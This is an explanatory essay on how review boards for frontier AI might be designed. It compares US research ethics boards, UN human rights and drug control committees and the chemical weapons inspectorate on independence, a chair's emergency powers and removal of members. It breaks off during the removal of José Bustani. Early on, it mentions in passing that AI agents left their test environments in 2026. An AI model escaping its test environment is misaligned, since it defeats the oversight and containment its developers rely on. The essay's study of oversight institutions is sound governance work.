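# Review boards for frontier AI: independent experts, the powers of the chair, and who can remove them

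## What a review board is and what a chair may decide alone

A review board is a standing group that examines the conduct or safety of others and advises, reports or decides on it. Universities, hospitals, treaty organisations and companies have such boards, and the members are often experts with jobs elsewhere. The boards' powers differ widely. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes several boards in the technology industry. Microsoft's AETHER committee advises the company's leadership on AI. An ethics board at Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, published two annual reports. A board can also investigate by interviewing staff and reading internal policies, or by hiring an outside auditor. The strongest boards make binding decisions. An American research ethics board can refuse a study, and no university official may then allow it.

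Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, strains this arrangement because an incident can unfold in days, as when AI agents left their test environments in 2026. Boards of part-time experts meet much less often. Axon's board held two official meetings a year, and Google had planned four for the advisory council it announced in 2019 and shut down a week later. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board cannot respond adequately to an emergency if it has no power to meet at short notice, or may do so only when the company asks.

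Someone therefore has to act between meetings, and the chair is the natural choice. But an expert board is valuable because nobody can dictate its judgement. If the chair has wide powers, a company or government can influence decisions by pressuring or replacing one person, or by choosing someone sympathetic from the start.

### Four kinds of independence

A review board is independent when no interested party can dictate its members' conclusions. Independence involves four conditions, and a board can meet three but fail the fourth.

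A review board most clearly lacks independence from the companies it reviews when its members are their employees. Senior management can then disband the board, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have little protection, as Schuett and colleagues point out. These problems would remain even if the board had outside funding, open files and no government influence.

Independence from governments is a separate matter. A scientist with no company ties, a guaranteed fee and full access to the evidence may still owe her career to a ministry that wants a certain answer. The usual remedy is to have members serve in a personal capacity, which means they take no instructions from a government, an employer or whoever nominated them. But a government that cannot instruct an expert can still decline to nominate her again.

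A review board can lack financial independence even when it is a wholly separate organisation. American research ethics boards began inside universities and hospitals, but boards with no link to any research institution now conduct many of the reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that these boards' share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. Some policymakers have asked whether the desire for revenue leads some of them to review more studies less carefully. At a 2009 congressional hearing covered by BioWorld, Representative Bart Stupak raised the possibility that researchers shop for the board that approves studies fastest and most cheaply. If they do, strict boards would lose customers, which gives boards a reason to be lenient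 even if nobody tells them to be.

Independence in information means that a board can find out what it needs without relying on what the reviewed party chooses to show. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, yet nine of the eleven resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. The company's money had not bought their agreement, but the board had no chance to weigh the plan before the public heard of it. Outsiders can judge a company more freely than its employees can, but they take longer to get the facts and understand them, so an external board needs a firm right to documents.

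### Procedure and judgement

A delegated procedure is a rule that lets the chair, one member or a small group take certain steps on behalf of the whole board. In principle, the board delegates only procedural steps: calling a meeting, assigning a case, asking for documents, and ordering a temporary measure until the members can meet. The members together decide questions of substance, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

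The line between the board's decisions and the chair's is less firm than it looks. Suppose a board of twelve has to decide whether a company tested a new model properly. The chair must name a rapporteur, the member who handles the case and reports on it to the rest. One candidate has argued for years that such tests miss deceptive behaviour, and another helped to design similar tests. Both are honest and well qualified, but they would ask for different documents, question different engineers and write different drafts. Busy colleagues tend to amend a draft rather than start again, so the chair may settle much of the finding before anyone votes by choosing between them.

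### Research ethics boards in the United States

Institutional review boards (IRBs), which review research on human subjects in the United States, have used a delegated procedure for more than forty years. Congress required such boards in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service recorded the course of syphilis in Black men without offering them penicillin. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI company's ethics board could serve as an IRB for model releases, considering safety in general and not only the safety of research subjects.

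The current rules are in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 46.107 requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific and one whose main concerns are not. At least one member must have no tie to the institution, either directly or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project must recuse themselves, which means taking no part in its review except to give information the board requests. The board may invite outside specialists, but they do not vote. A board of four employees and one outsider can meet these requirements.

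Under Section 46.108, a decision counts only if a quorum is present, meaning a majority of the board, including at least one non-scientist. Approval takes a majority of those present. On a board of five, three members can meet and two of them can approve a study.

Boards must decide in meetings, except when section 46.110 allows expedited review. Expedited review covers minor changes to approved research, some limited reviews of otherwise exempt studies, and types of study on a list that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes, provided the study carries no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means that harm is no more likely or more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in a routine examination. The chair may conduct the review alone or designate one or more experienced members to do it. The reviewer can approve the study or require changes, but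 only the full board can reject it.

The idea came from a national commission on research ethics, whose report appeared in the Federal Register (1978), the government's official gazette. The commissioners thought discussion among members was important to a board's success, but they also saw that busy boards kept reviewing the same harmless types of study, which left less time for the serious ones. Any study with a problem over consent or the reduction of risk was to go to the full board. The commissioners wanted every member to be told promptly what a reviewer had approved, and any member to be able to demand a full review.

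When HHS issued its rules in the Federal Register (1981), it kept the requirement that members be told of the chair's approvals but left out a member's right to demand a review. A member who thinks the chair has made a mistake therefore has no federal right to call the study back alone. Of about 75 public comments on expedited review, most favoured it, a few objected that it gave the chair too much power, and a few proposed a subcommittee of three. HHS let each board choose between one reviewer and several. It refused to let staff review studies unless they became members, which keeps the decision away from the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare a board's work.

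This is a mild form of the rapporteur problem. The chair picks the reviewer, who decides whether a listed study really is minimal-risk and therefore whether the full board debates it. The record-keeping rules also favor a minimal-risk finding. Under section 46.115, an institution must keep the reviewer's reasons for finding that a listed study poses more than minimal risk, but not for finding that it is minimal-risk, so a reviewer who finds the higher risk has more to write.

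### Approving alone and stopping alone

The chair may approve a study alone but not reject one, because wrongly approving a truly minimal-risk study does little damage, while a wrong rejection takes a project away from a researcher on the word of one colleague. Section 46.109 also requires a board that rejects a study to give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, which is better suited to a group that has debated the decision.

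A board guarding against catastrophe faces a different balance. Let *p* be the chance that an activity causes harm before the full board can meet, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of halting the activity until then. On a simple reckoning of expected cost, a halt is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

For a questionnaire study, the expected harm (its probability *p* times its size *H*) is close to zero. For a frontier model, *H* may be so large that even a small *p* justifies a halt. If a week's halt costs $10 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm justifies it once the harm would exceed $10 billion. A board overseeing such a model would want its chair to be able to stop an activity alone, but not to clear one alone.

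Some research ethics boards already have this reverse power. Section 46.113 allows an IRB to suspend research that breaks the IRB's requirements or has led to unexpected serious harm, but it doesn't mention the chair, and institutions differ on whether the chair may act alone. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *Suspension or Termination of Approval for Cause* (2025) lets the chair, the vice-chair or an experienced reviewer suspend a study when a report indicates an immediate risk of harm, and the board then receives a report of the suspension. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 9-3* lets the chair or vice-chair suspend research urgently, but the full board must afterwards decide whether to continue or lift the suspension. The College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #31 Suspension or Termination of IRB Approval and Report Form* requires the full board to vote on any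 suspension at a meeting with a quorum.

The general case for delegation is that an officer can act immediately, which may prevent harm before the board next meets, and that handing over routine matters gives the board more time for hard ones. Individual members can still hold power when a board refuses to delegate. The 1978 commissioners rejected a unanimity rule because it would give single members too much power and tempt institutions to appoint people who think alike. In 1981, critics of the quorum rule pointed out that a board's only non-scientist could block it by staying away. HHS answered that it expected no such sabotage and that a board could have more than one non-scientist.

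One argument against letting the chair decide alone is the loss of debate. HHS rejected a request to allow approval by mail because members who never talk to each other may review less deeply, and that concern applies even more to a chair acting alone. One person is also easier to pressure than a majority. Even a temporary halt may permanently damage a company if it comes just before a product launch, and a suspension with no review date lasts as long as the chair can put off the board's meeting.

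The Michigan State arrangement meets many of these objections, since the chair gains time and the board still makes the judgement. But it depends on the chair being willing to use the power, and the rule does little to constrain a company that can dismiss the chair for halting a release. Schuett and colleagues therefore argue that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that a member's decisions on substance should never be grounds. Allowing dismissal only on stated grounds like these is called removal for cause.

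### What government auditors found

Good rules did not stop one review board from approving a fake study when GAO investigators tested the system under cover in 2008 and 2009. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent the study plan to three real, independent boards. Two raised so many questions that the investigators stopped seeking their approval. One of these asked for the results of animal tests that the plan mentioned but that did not exist. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board judged it "probably very safe" and approved it after minor edits. Its members had accepted a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already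 cleared the device, although a search of the agency's public database would have shown no such clearance.

The investigators picked only three boards, partly for their light paperwork, so the case cannot show how common such failures are. The third board approved the study by a unanimous vote of its members, not by a decision of the chair alone. Voting as a group did not protect them, because every fact they had came from the applicant. The other two boards avoided the same failure simply by asking for documents.

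The investigators also set up a fake board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board and then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company, which would have let the company apply for federal research money. Officials told GAO that the department did not check whether such applications were factual. The other board, which had approved the device, stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

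GAO's 2023 report examined oversight of the boards, of which there were about 2,300 in the United States. The HHS office responsible for human research protections aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, while FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections the risks called for, and neither had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. HHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed three as open in December 2025, and the HHS office blamed staff cuts for slow progress. The fourth was that the agencies examine ways to measure the boards' effectiveness and adopt them as appropriate. GAO closed it after a round of expert meetings, though HHS had adopted no new measure. After half a century, the boards' rules are well documented, but there is still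 little evidence of how well they work.

### Five questions for any board

The differences between one board and another come out most clearly in the answers to five questions:

1. Who appoints the members?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may the chair, or another single officer, do alone?
4. Who can undo that step?
5. Who can remove a member?

For research ethics boards, federal rules answer the third question in detail and the fourth in part. Sections 46.107 to 46.110 do not specify who appoints members, and they set no terms for pay or dismissal. This omission was at least partly deliberate. In 1981, when FDA was issuing parallel rules for the products it regulates, commenters proposed automatically dismissing anyone who missed two meetings in a row without good cause. FDA replied that each institution or board should make its own rules on membership and attendance. Nothing in these sections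 prevents a university from choosing, paying and dismissing the people who review its own research.

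## United Nations human rights and drug control committees

The committees that monitor human rights treaties have the same problem as a university's research board, because the states they review choose their members. The treaties reduce this problem by spreading the choice over many states and making members very hard to dismiss. The classic example is the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that protects rights including life, fair trials and free speech. States report to the Committee on their own conduct, and it replies with criticisms and recommendations. Individuals can also complain to the Committee about states that have joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the Covenant had 174 parties in March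 2025 and the Protocol had 116.

### Elections and votes

Articles 28 to 39 of the Covenant set up a committee of 18 members. Each state may nominate up to two of its own nationals, who must have high moral character and recognised competence in human rights. The states then vote by secret ballot at a meeting that at least two-thirds of them must attend. To be elected, a candidate needs votes from more than half the states present and voting. The Covenant has 174 parties, so at least 116 must attend, and 59 votes can be enough to win a seat. No state may have two nationals on the Committee.

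Members serve in a personal capacity for four years, and half the seats come up for election every two years. A member may stand again only if a state renominates her, and states may nominate only their own nationals, so her own government usually decides whether she can stand again. The Covenant requires members to promise to act impartially and conscientiously. The UN Human Rights Committee's own *Rules of procedure of the Human Rights Committee* (2021) add the word "independently" to the promise.

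Twelve members make a quorum, and a decision takes a majority of those present, so as few as seven members can make a decision. That is 39 percent of the full Committee, about the same share as on a small American research board, where two of five members can approve a study. A six-six tie defeats a proposal. Members normally look for consensus first, but the chair must call a vote if any member asks for one.

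The number of votes needed is less clear for complaints, because Rule 97 requires only a majority of members "present and voting" to find that a state has violated the Covenant. If abstainers do not count as voting, twelve members could find a violation by four votes to three, with five abstentions. But the Covenant itself requires a majority of the members present, so seven is the safer figure.

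### A complaint between sessions

The Committee normally holds three sessions a year, which is no help to a prisoner whose execution is a week away. The chair may call a special session after consulting the other officers, but members must receive at least 18 days' notice. In 1989 the Committee therefore decided to let one member, the special rapporteur on new communications and interim measures, handle urgent complaints as they arrive. Interim measures are temporary steps that protect a complainant from irreparable harm while the Committee considers the case. The UN Human Rights Committee's *The mandate of the Special Rapporteur on New Communications and Interim Measures* (2014) and the current rules lay down the procedure:

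1. The secretariat reads the complaint. It answers hopeless ones itself, such as a complaint against a state that never joined the Protocol, and summarises the others for the rapporteur.
2. The rapporteur decides whether to register the complaint. Only a registered complaint can lead to interim measures.
3. If the state might do something irreversible, typically an execution or a deportation to a country that practises torture, the rapporteur asks it in the Committee's name to hold off. Where the danger is doubtful, the rapporteur can make a "provisional" request and reconsider it after hearing from both sides.
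4. The state has six months to answer the complaint. It may argue against the interim request at any stage.
5. A working group of at least five members examines the case and makes recommendations, and the full Committee decides whether the state violated the Covenant.

The rapporteur's power lasts until the working group begins to consider whether the Committee can hear the complaint. From then until the group considers the substance of the complaint, the chair holds the power between sessions and consults the rapporteur where necessary. Since 2013 the rapporteur has also had an alternate, so urgent requests need not wait when the rapporteur is away.

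This is close to the emergency power a frontier AI board would want. One person can ask for a halt, the request implies no finding against the state, and the Committee can withdraw it. Delaying an execution for some months does a state little harm, but the Committee cannot protect someone who has already been executed.

A refusal to act can be just as irreversible, and the safeguards against it are weaker. The rules provide no appeal to the full Committee when the rapporteur declines to register a complaint. Members have a right to see the full text of registered complaints, but the rules give them no such right for unregistered ones. The rapporteur also selects the cases for each session, mostly in order of registration, with priority for urgent or important ones. The cases the Committee considers could therefore differ considerably depending on how cautious the rapporteur is.

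The rules let a single member bring some delegated decisions back to the whole Committee. The working group may reject a complaint as inadmissible if all its members agree, but any Committee member can demand a full discussion. Any member can also demand one for decisions by the Bureau, which consists of the chair, three vice-chairs and the member who prepares the annual report. For complaints that repeat earlier cases, one or two rapporteurs draft a recommendation, which becomes the Committee's decision unless a member objects. American research ethics boards have no equivalent federal rule for expedited review by a chair.

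The chair's other solo powers are modest. In an exceptional situation between sessions, the chair can request a special report from a state after consulting the members. During meetings the chair rules on points of order, and a majority of those present can overturn the ruling.

### The executions in the Philippines

In July 1999 the Philippines executed three men despite a request from the UN Human Rights Committee to delay. A court had sentenced Dante Piandiong, Jesus Morallos and Archie Bulan to death in 1994 for a robbery in which a policeman died. The president's office granted a three-month reprieve on 5 April 1999, a day before the planned execution. The Committee's *Piandiong et al v. The Philippines* (2000) recounts that the men's lawyers complained to the Committee on 15 June. On 23 June the rapporteur sent the complaint to the government and asked it not to carry out the sentences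 while the case was open.

On 7 July the lawyers reported that the government had issued a warrant to execute the men the next day. The Committee contacted the country's representative in Geneva and learned that the executions would go ahead because the government believed the men had received a fair trial. The Philippine Supreme Court refused to intervene on 8 July, and the men died by lethal injection that afternoon. The rapporteur had acted within eight days of the complaint and given the government another fifteen days, so delegating to the rapporteur had solved the problem of speed but could not make the government comply.

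The government later argued that the complaint came too late, an objection that any emergency procedure has to face. It said the lawyers could have complained in March 1998, when the Supreme Court rejected their last motions. Instead, they had asked the president for mercy and turned to the Committee only when the reprieve was nearly over. In the government's view, asking for mercy meant accepting the court's judgment, and the late complaint made a mockery of Philippine justice. The Committee replied that nothing in the Protocol bars a complaint after a failed plea for clemency, and that the government had not shown how waiting would have obstructed justice.

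The Committee gave its decision in October 2000, fifteen months after the executions. It reasoned that a state joining the Protocol agrees to let the Committee examine complaints in good faith. It considered killing the complainant first a "grave breach" of the Protocol because this makes the examination pointless. However, the Committee found no violation of the Covenant on the complaint itself. Four of the fifteen participating members dissented on other points, but none disputed the breach.

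The duty to wait therefore applied whether or not the complaint was right. A temporary halt on an AI company needs the same rule, because a company that could ignore any halt it thought unfounded would be judging its own case. But the UN Human Rights Committee could not impose a penalty. Its follow-up rapporteur consulted Philippine diplomats, and its records show no further information from the government. In later observations on the Philippines, the Committee told the country to set up procedures for complying with interim requests.

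The Committee has since strengthened its rule on interim measures. The version in force in 2014 referred to measures that "may be desirable". In the current rule 94, the Committee describes a failure to comply as incompatible with the state's duty of good faith under the Protocol. However, the Committee wrote this rule itself, and lawyers have disputed whether its interim requests bind states.

### Removal by colleagues

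No government can dismiss a member of the Human Rights Committee during her term. Under article 33 of the Covenant, a member loses her seat if all the other members, seventeen on a full committee, agree that she has stopped performing her functions for any reason except a temporary absence. A single colleague can therefore block her removal. If they all agree, the chair notifies the UN Secretary-General, who must declare the seat vacant, and the states elect a replacement if more than six months of the term remain.

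The rule protects an outspoken member very well, but it protects a compromised one almost as well, because a member who attends every session and votes as her foreign ministry wishes still appears to be performing her functions. The rules also do not provide for dismissing a chair, whom the members elect for two years and may re-elect.

The International Narcotics Control Board has a wider ground for removing members and a lower threshold. The Board supervises the legal supply of narcotic drugs and works to limit production to medical and scientific needs. If a government sends no figures, the Board can estimate the country's requirements itself. Its rules come from the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975). The UN Economic and Social Council, a body of member states, elects the Board's thirteen members for five years. It chooses ten from government nominees and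 three, who must have medical or pharmaceutical experience, from a list of at least five people supplied by the World Health Organization.

Article 9 requires members to be competent, impartial and disinterested, and bars them from any post or activity that could impair their impartiality. Under article 10, the Council may dismiss a member who no longer meets these conditions, but only if at least nine Board members vote to recommend it. The quorum is eight, so a meeting of only eight members cannot recommend a dismissal. If the accused member votes against dismissal, nine of the other twelve must vote for it.

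A dismissal must begin with the Board and be completed by the Council, so governments on the Council cannot remove a member on their own. Article 10's ground for dismissal is also better suited than article 33's to experts whose outside interests change. If a member of an AI review board took a consultancy with a developer halfway through her term, she could lose her seat under a rule like article 10, but under a rule like article 33 she could keep it as long as she kept working.

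Under a separate rule in the Single Convention, a member who misses three consecutive sessions counts as having resigned, with no vote needed. The convention also requires the Council to secure the Board's "full technical independence", and the UN Economic and Social Council's *Administrative arrangements to ensure the full technical independence* (1967) addresses this duty. The Covenant contains no comparable promise for the Human Rights Committee, which depends on the Secretary-General for its staff.

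### The Addis Ababa guidelines

Meeting in Addis Ababa in June 2012, the chairs of the human rights treaty committees tried to fill some of these gaps by endorsing the United Nations' *Guidelines on the independence and impartiality of members* (2012), usually known as the Addis Ababa guidelines. Under the guidelines, members must be independent and appear so to a reasonable observer. They may not seek or accept instructions from anyone, and they answer only to their conscience and their committee. The guidelines list nationality, past and present jobs, membership of organisations and family ties as possible sources of conflicts of interest.

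Recusal is the main remedy for conflicts of interest. A member with a conflict over a state's report may watch the public meetings but must leave the private ones, including those where colleagues draft their conclusions. A member may not take part in considering a complaint against her own country. The guidelines state that political affiliation with the executive branch of a government compromises independence, so members should avoid posts that clash with their role as independent experts. The same caution applies to people with decision-making positions in companies, universities and campaign groups.

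The chairs could only "strongly recommend" the guidelines to each committee, but the Human Rights Committee then wrote all except the preamble into its rules, replacing guidelines it had adopted in 1998. Critics' objection that the guidelines do not bind anyone is therefore only partly true. The committee's rules also let it decide whether a member has a conflict of interest in a particular complaint, and that member cannot vote on the question.

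Enforcement is still weak. Compliance depends first on each member's conscience. The chair must remind members of the guidelines when needed, and the committee may take any measures it considers necessary. However, it cannot create new grounds for dismissal, because the guidelines leave removal to the treaties.

### Officials on the Committee

States can still nominate and elect serving officials, because Articles 28 to 31 of the Covenant do not forbid it. The chairs' warning against ties to the executive suggests that such candidates sometimes win. LRWC (2020), a brief on committee elections by Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada, surveys the problem and campaigners' demands for nominations and elections on merit.

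Government officials can bring useful knowledge of how ministries work, and each has only one vote among eighteen. They also recuse themselves from their own country's reports and complaints. But a diplomat may still vote on matters involving an ally or rival of her government, and when seven votes can carry a decision, a few such members can affect the outcome. A stricter rule could bar people from holding government office while they serve, though this would exclude some candidates with practical experience.

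### Pay and cancelled sessions

Another complaint is that members are unpaid or poorly supported. The Covenant entitles them to payment from UN funds but lets the General Assembly set the terms, so a token sum would satisfy it. The Single Convention entitles Board members to "adequate remuneration", but the General Assembly decides what is adequate. Paying members through the UN keeps each expert's own government from controlling her fee. If the fee is very small, though, she must earn her living elsewhere, perhaps at a state university or ministry, where she would again depend on her government.

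The shortage of money for meetings has done more visible damage. After the secretariat confirmed that the UN could afford only two sessions a year for the committees instead of three, the CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee* (2025) reported a joint appeal by more than 30 organisations. Across all the treaty committees, a 40 percent cut in meeting time in 2025 led to about 30 percent fewer reviews of states, according to *HRC63* (2026), in which the advocacy group International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) describes a joint statement by 185 organisations.

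ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), published in November, reports that the UN cancelled about 40 percent of the committees' scheduled meeting time that year, postponing 51 reviews of states and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints. The Human Rights Committee lost some of its staff and, for the second year running, an entire session. One session of the committee on economic and social rights shrank from four weeks to two and a half, and the committee's chair warned that the gap between reviews of a state could reach 14 years. Clearing the system-wide backlog of state reports would take almost four years, compared with two in 2023.

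This crisis comes from a UN-wide cash shortage, and the figures do not show that any state cut the budget to escape a review. The General Assembly changed a longstanding rule on 30 June 2026 to ease the shortage, but Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) found that severe funding problems remained. The 185 organisations called the crisis political as well as financial and asked for sustainable funding from the UN's regular budget, reviews scheduled well in advance and investment in digital tools. In November the draft resolution before the General Assembly's human rights committee contained no new measures.

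The Human Rights Committee can save some time on its own. Its rules let it split into two chambers to examine reports and complaints, and its shortcut for repetitive complaints lets it skip some debates. Both measures still require staff, and the full Committee must approve the conclusions on every state report.

When the Committee's sessions are cancelled, the rapporteur can still ask a state to stop an execution, but the full decision comes later. A request that one member made as a stopgap may therefore restrain a state for an extra year. An AI board whose chair can halt a model "until the board meets" would have the same weakness if someone else controlled its meeting budget.

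## The chemical weapons treaty: inspections that proceed unless a council stops them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons since 1997. The OPCW can send inspectors to almost any site in a member country at very short notice. The Human Rights Committee can ask a government to wait, but has no inspectors to send if the government refuses. Some proposed AI treaties borrow from arms control agreements like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

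### Three organs and a scientific board

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization* divides the work among three organs. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year, adopts the budget and elects the Executive Council. The Council has 41 member states, which serve two-year terms and supervise the organisation between the Conference's meetings. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and some usually go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, consists of the inspectors and other staff under a Director-General.

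Council members are governments, so nobody expects them to judge in a personal capacity. The convention instead requires the secretariat to be independent. The Director-General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Conference appoints the Director-General for four years on the Council's recommendation and may renew the appointment once.

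The Conference and the Council count votes differently. On matters of substance, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference first seeks consensus and delays any vote by 24 hours, but then needs only two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board, which is closer to the expert boards described earlier. The Director-General appoints its members for their scientific expertise after consulting member states, which may submit lists of candidates. They serve as individuals, under terms of reference that the Conference adopts. The Board advises the Director-General, who can then give specialised advice to the Conference, the Council or member states.

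The Director-General also organises the Board's work and, after consulting its members, may set up temporary groups of experts. This arrangement shields the scientists from direct government instructions but makes them dependent on one officer. Article VIII has no rule on dismissing a Board member and no provision for the Board to report directly to member states. A Director-General under political pressure could choose not to ask the Board an awkward question.

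### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover sites that states have declared. In a challenge inspection, a member state that suspects a violation asks the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, declared or not. The requesting state may first ask the other for an explanation, which is due within ten days, but it does not have to.

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary case in which the United States suspects a fictional country of making chemical weapons at a state-owned industrial complex. At 7:45 on a Monday morning, American diplomats hand the Director-General a request for a challenge inspection and fax it to all 41 Council members.

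The Director-General must acknowledge the request by 8:45. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Director-General immediately checks that the request contains the required information, such as the size and type of the site and the reasons for suspicion. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state correct it. The article does not let the Director-General reject a complete request because the evidence looks weak. Preparations begin once the request is complete.

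The Council meets at 1:00 p.m. and has until 7:45 p.m. to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and its discussions may not delay the preparations. In the workshop's scenario, the Council lacks the votes to stop the inspection.

Meanwhile, the Director-General chooses the team, which may not include nationals of either country, and turns the request into a mandate for the inspectors. The accused state must be told which site they want to see at least 12 hours before they arrive. The convention sets no fixed deadline for their arrival, only "the minimum time possible". In the scenario, the secretariat wants to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that fly to the country each have only ten seats per flight. The experts suggested sending a small advance team.

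The next set of deadlines runs from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. For an undeclared site, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets these limits:

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site. |
| 24 | The state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another. |
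| 36 | The state has brought the team to the perimeter. |
| 108 | The state has given the team access inside the requested perimeter. |

If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter after 36 hours, they may negotiate for up to 72 more, after which the state's proposed perimeter becomes final. Including the 12 hours' notice, a state can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting the inspectors in. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

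Five days gives a violator time to remove evidence, so the rules on access can cancel out the time saved by the rules on starting an inspection. The inspectors can watch the exits and check goods vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Tucker reports that in one trial inspection, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, and the inspectors had to concentrate on large trucks and tankers.

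Inside the site, the state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it conceals has nothing to do with the suspected violation. An AI inspectorate would need a different compromise, since the computers would be the main thing to inspect.

The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the secretariat to withhold unrelated confidential information. The Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost of the inspection.

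### Thirty-one votes to stop

The Council's power over a challenge inspection is an objection vote, a vote that can stop a step which otherwise goes ahead by itself. Article IX requires three-quarters of all Council members to vote against the inspection:

¾ × 41 = 30.75, which means 31 votes.

Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes. If both states sit on the Council, that is 31 of the other 39 members, or 79 percent. Nine members can let the inspection proceed by abstaining or staying away. As Tucker points out, excluding the two states has the same effect as counting them in favour of it. The inspection also goes ahead if the Council fails to meet in time. This could have happened in 2002, because many delegates worked in Brussels and might not have received instructions from their governments within 12 hours.

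If an inspection instead needed approval under the Council's ordinary rule, 28 members would have to vote for it. Suppose that 20 of the 39 eligible members oppose an inspection, ten support it and nine abstain. It goes ahead under Article IX, because 31 votes are needed to stop it, but it would fail under the approval rule, with only ten of the 28 votes required. Under that rule it would fail even with 27 votes in favour and none against if the other twelve members abstained.

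The nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, requires approval before an on-site inspection, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. This protects states better against malicious accusations. The chemical weapons treaty deals with most of that risk after the inspection, by reviewing whether the request was abusive. This makes sense if a needless inspection causes a few days' disruption while a missed one could leave a nerve gas factory running.

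### Why no state has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2021 (Bertha 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*), and none appears to have done so since, even though states have suspected each other of violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

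One explanation is that accusing another state is risky. The accuser must support its suspicion with information that may expose intelligence sources, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. Bertha adds that the longer states wait, the harder a first request becomes, because the first inspection will attract more attention and an inconclusive result could damage the whole procedure.

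In Syria, governments and international organisations also set up special investigations outside the convention's own procedures. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

The same reluctance continued in 2026. In February, five European countries accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in dart frogs. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, called for a formal investigation in *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny Shows Cost of Impunity* (2026). It complained that OPCW members had only issued diplomatic statements, kept Russia from co-chairing the Council and asked Russia for clarification.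 Ukraine (2026) backed the request for clarification in a statement to the Council.

The voting rule would make an inspection of Russia hard to stop. Ukraine won a Council seat for 2026–2028 and Russia did not, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. Ukraine could not vote on an inspection it had requested, and stopping the inspection would take votes from 31 of the other 40 members.

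The obstacle is therefore the request, which only a member state can make and which each has reasons to leave to another. The secretariat must tell the Council about doubts it cannot resolve, but it cannot start a challenge inspection on its own. An AI board with an objection vote would face the same problem if only companies or governments could request an inspection. Letting the board's own experts request one as well would help, but it would also give others more reason to pressure them.

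### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 member states removed the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, three years before his term was due to end. He had held the post since 1997, and in May 2000 the Conference had renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) recounts his removal.

On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign. Three weeks later the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Council. The motion needed 28 votes and failed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to seven with 43 abstentions.

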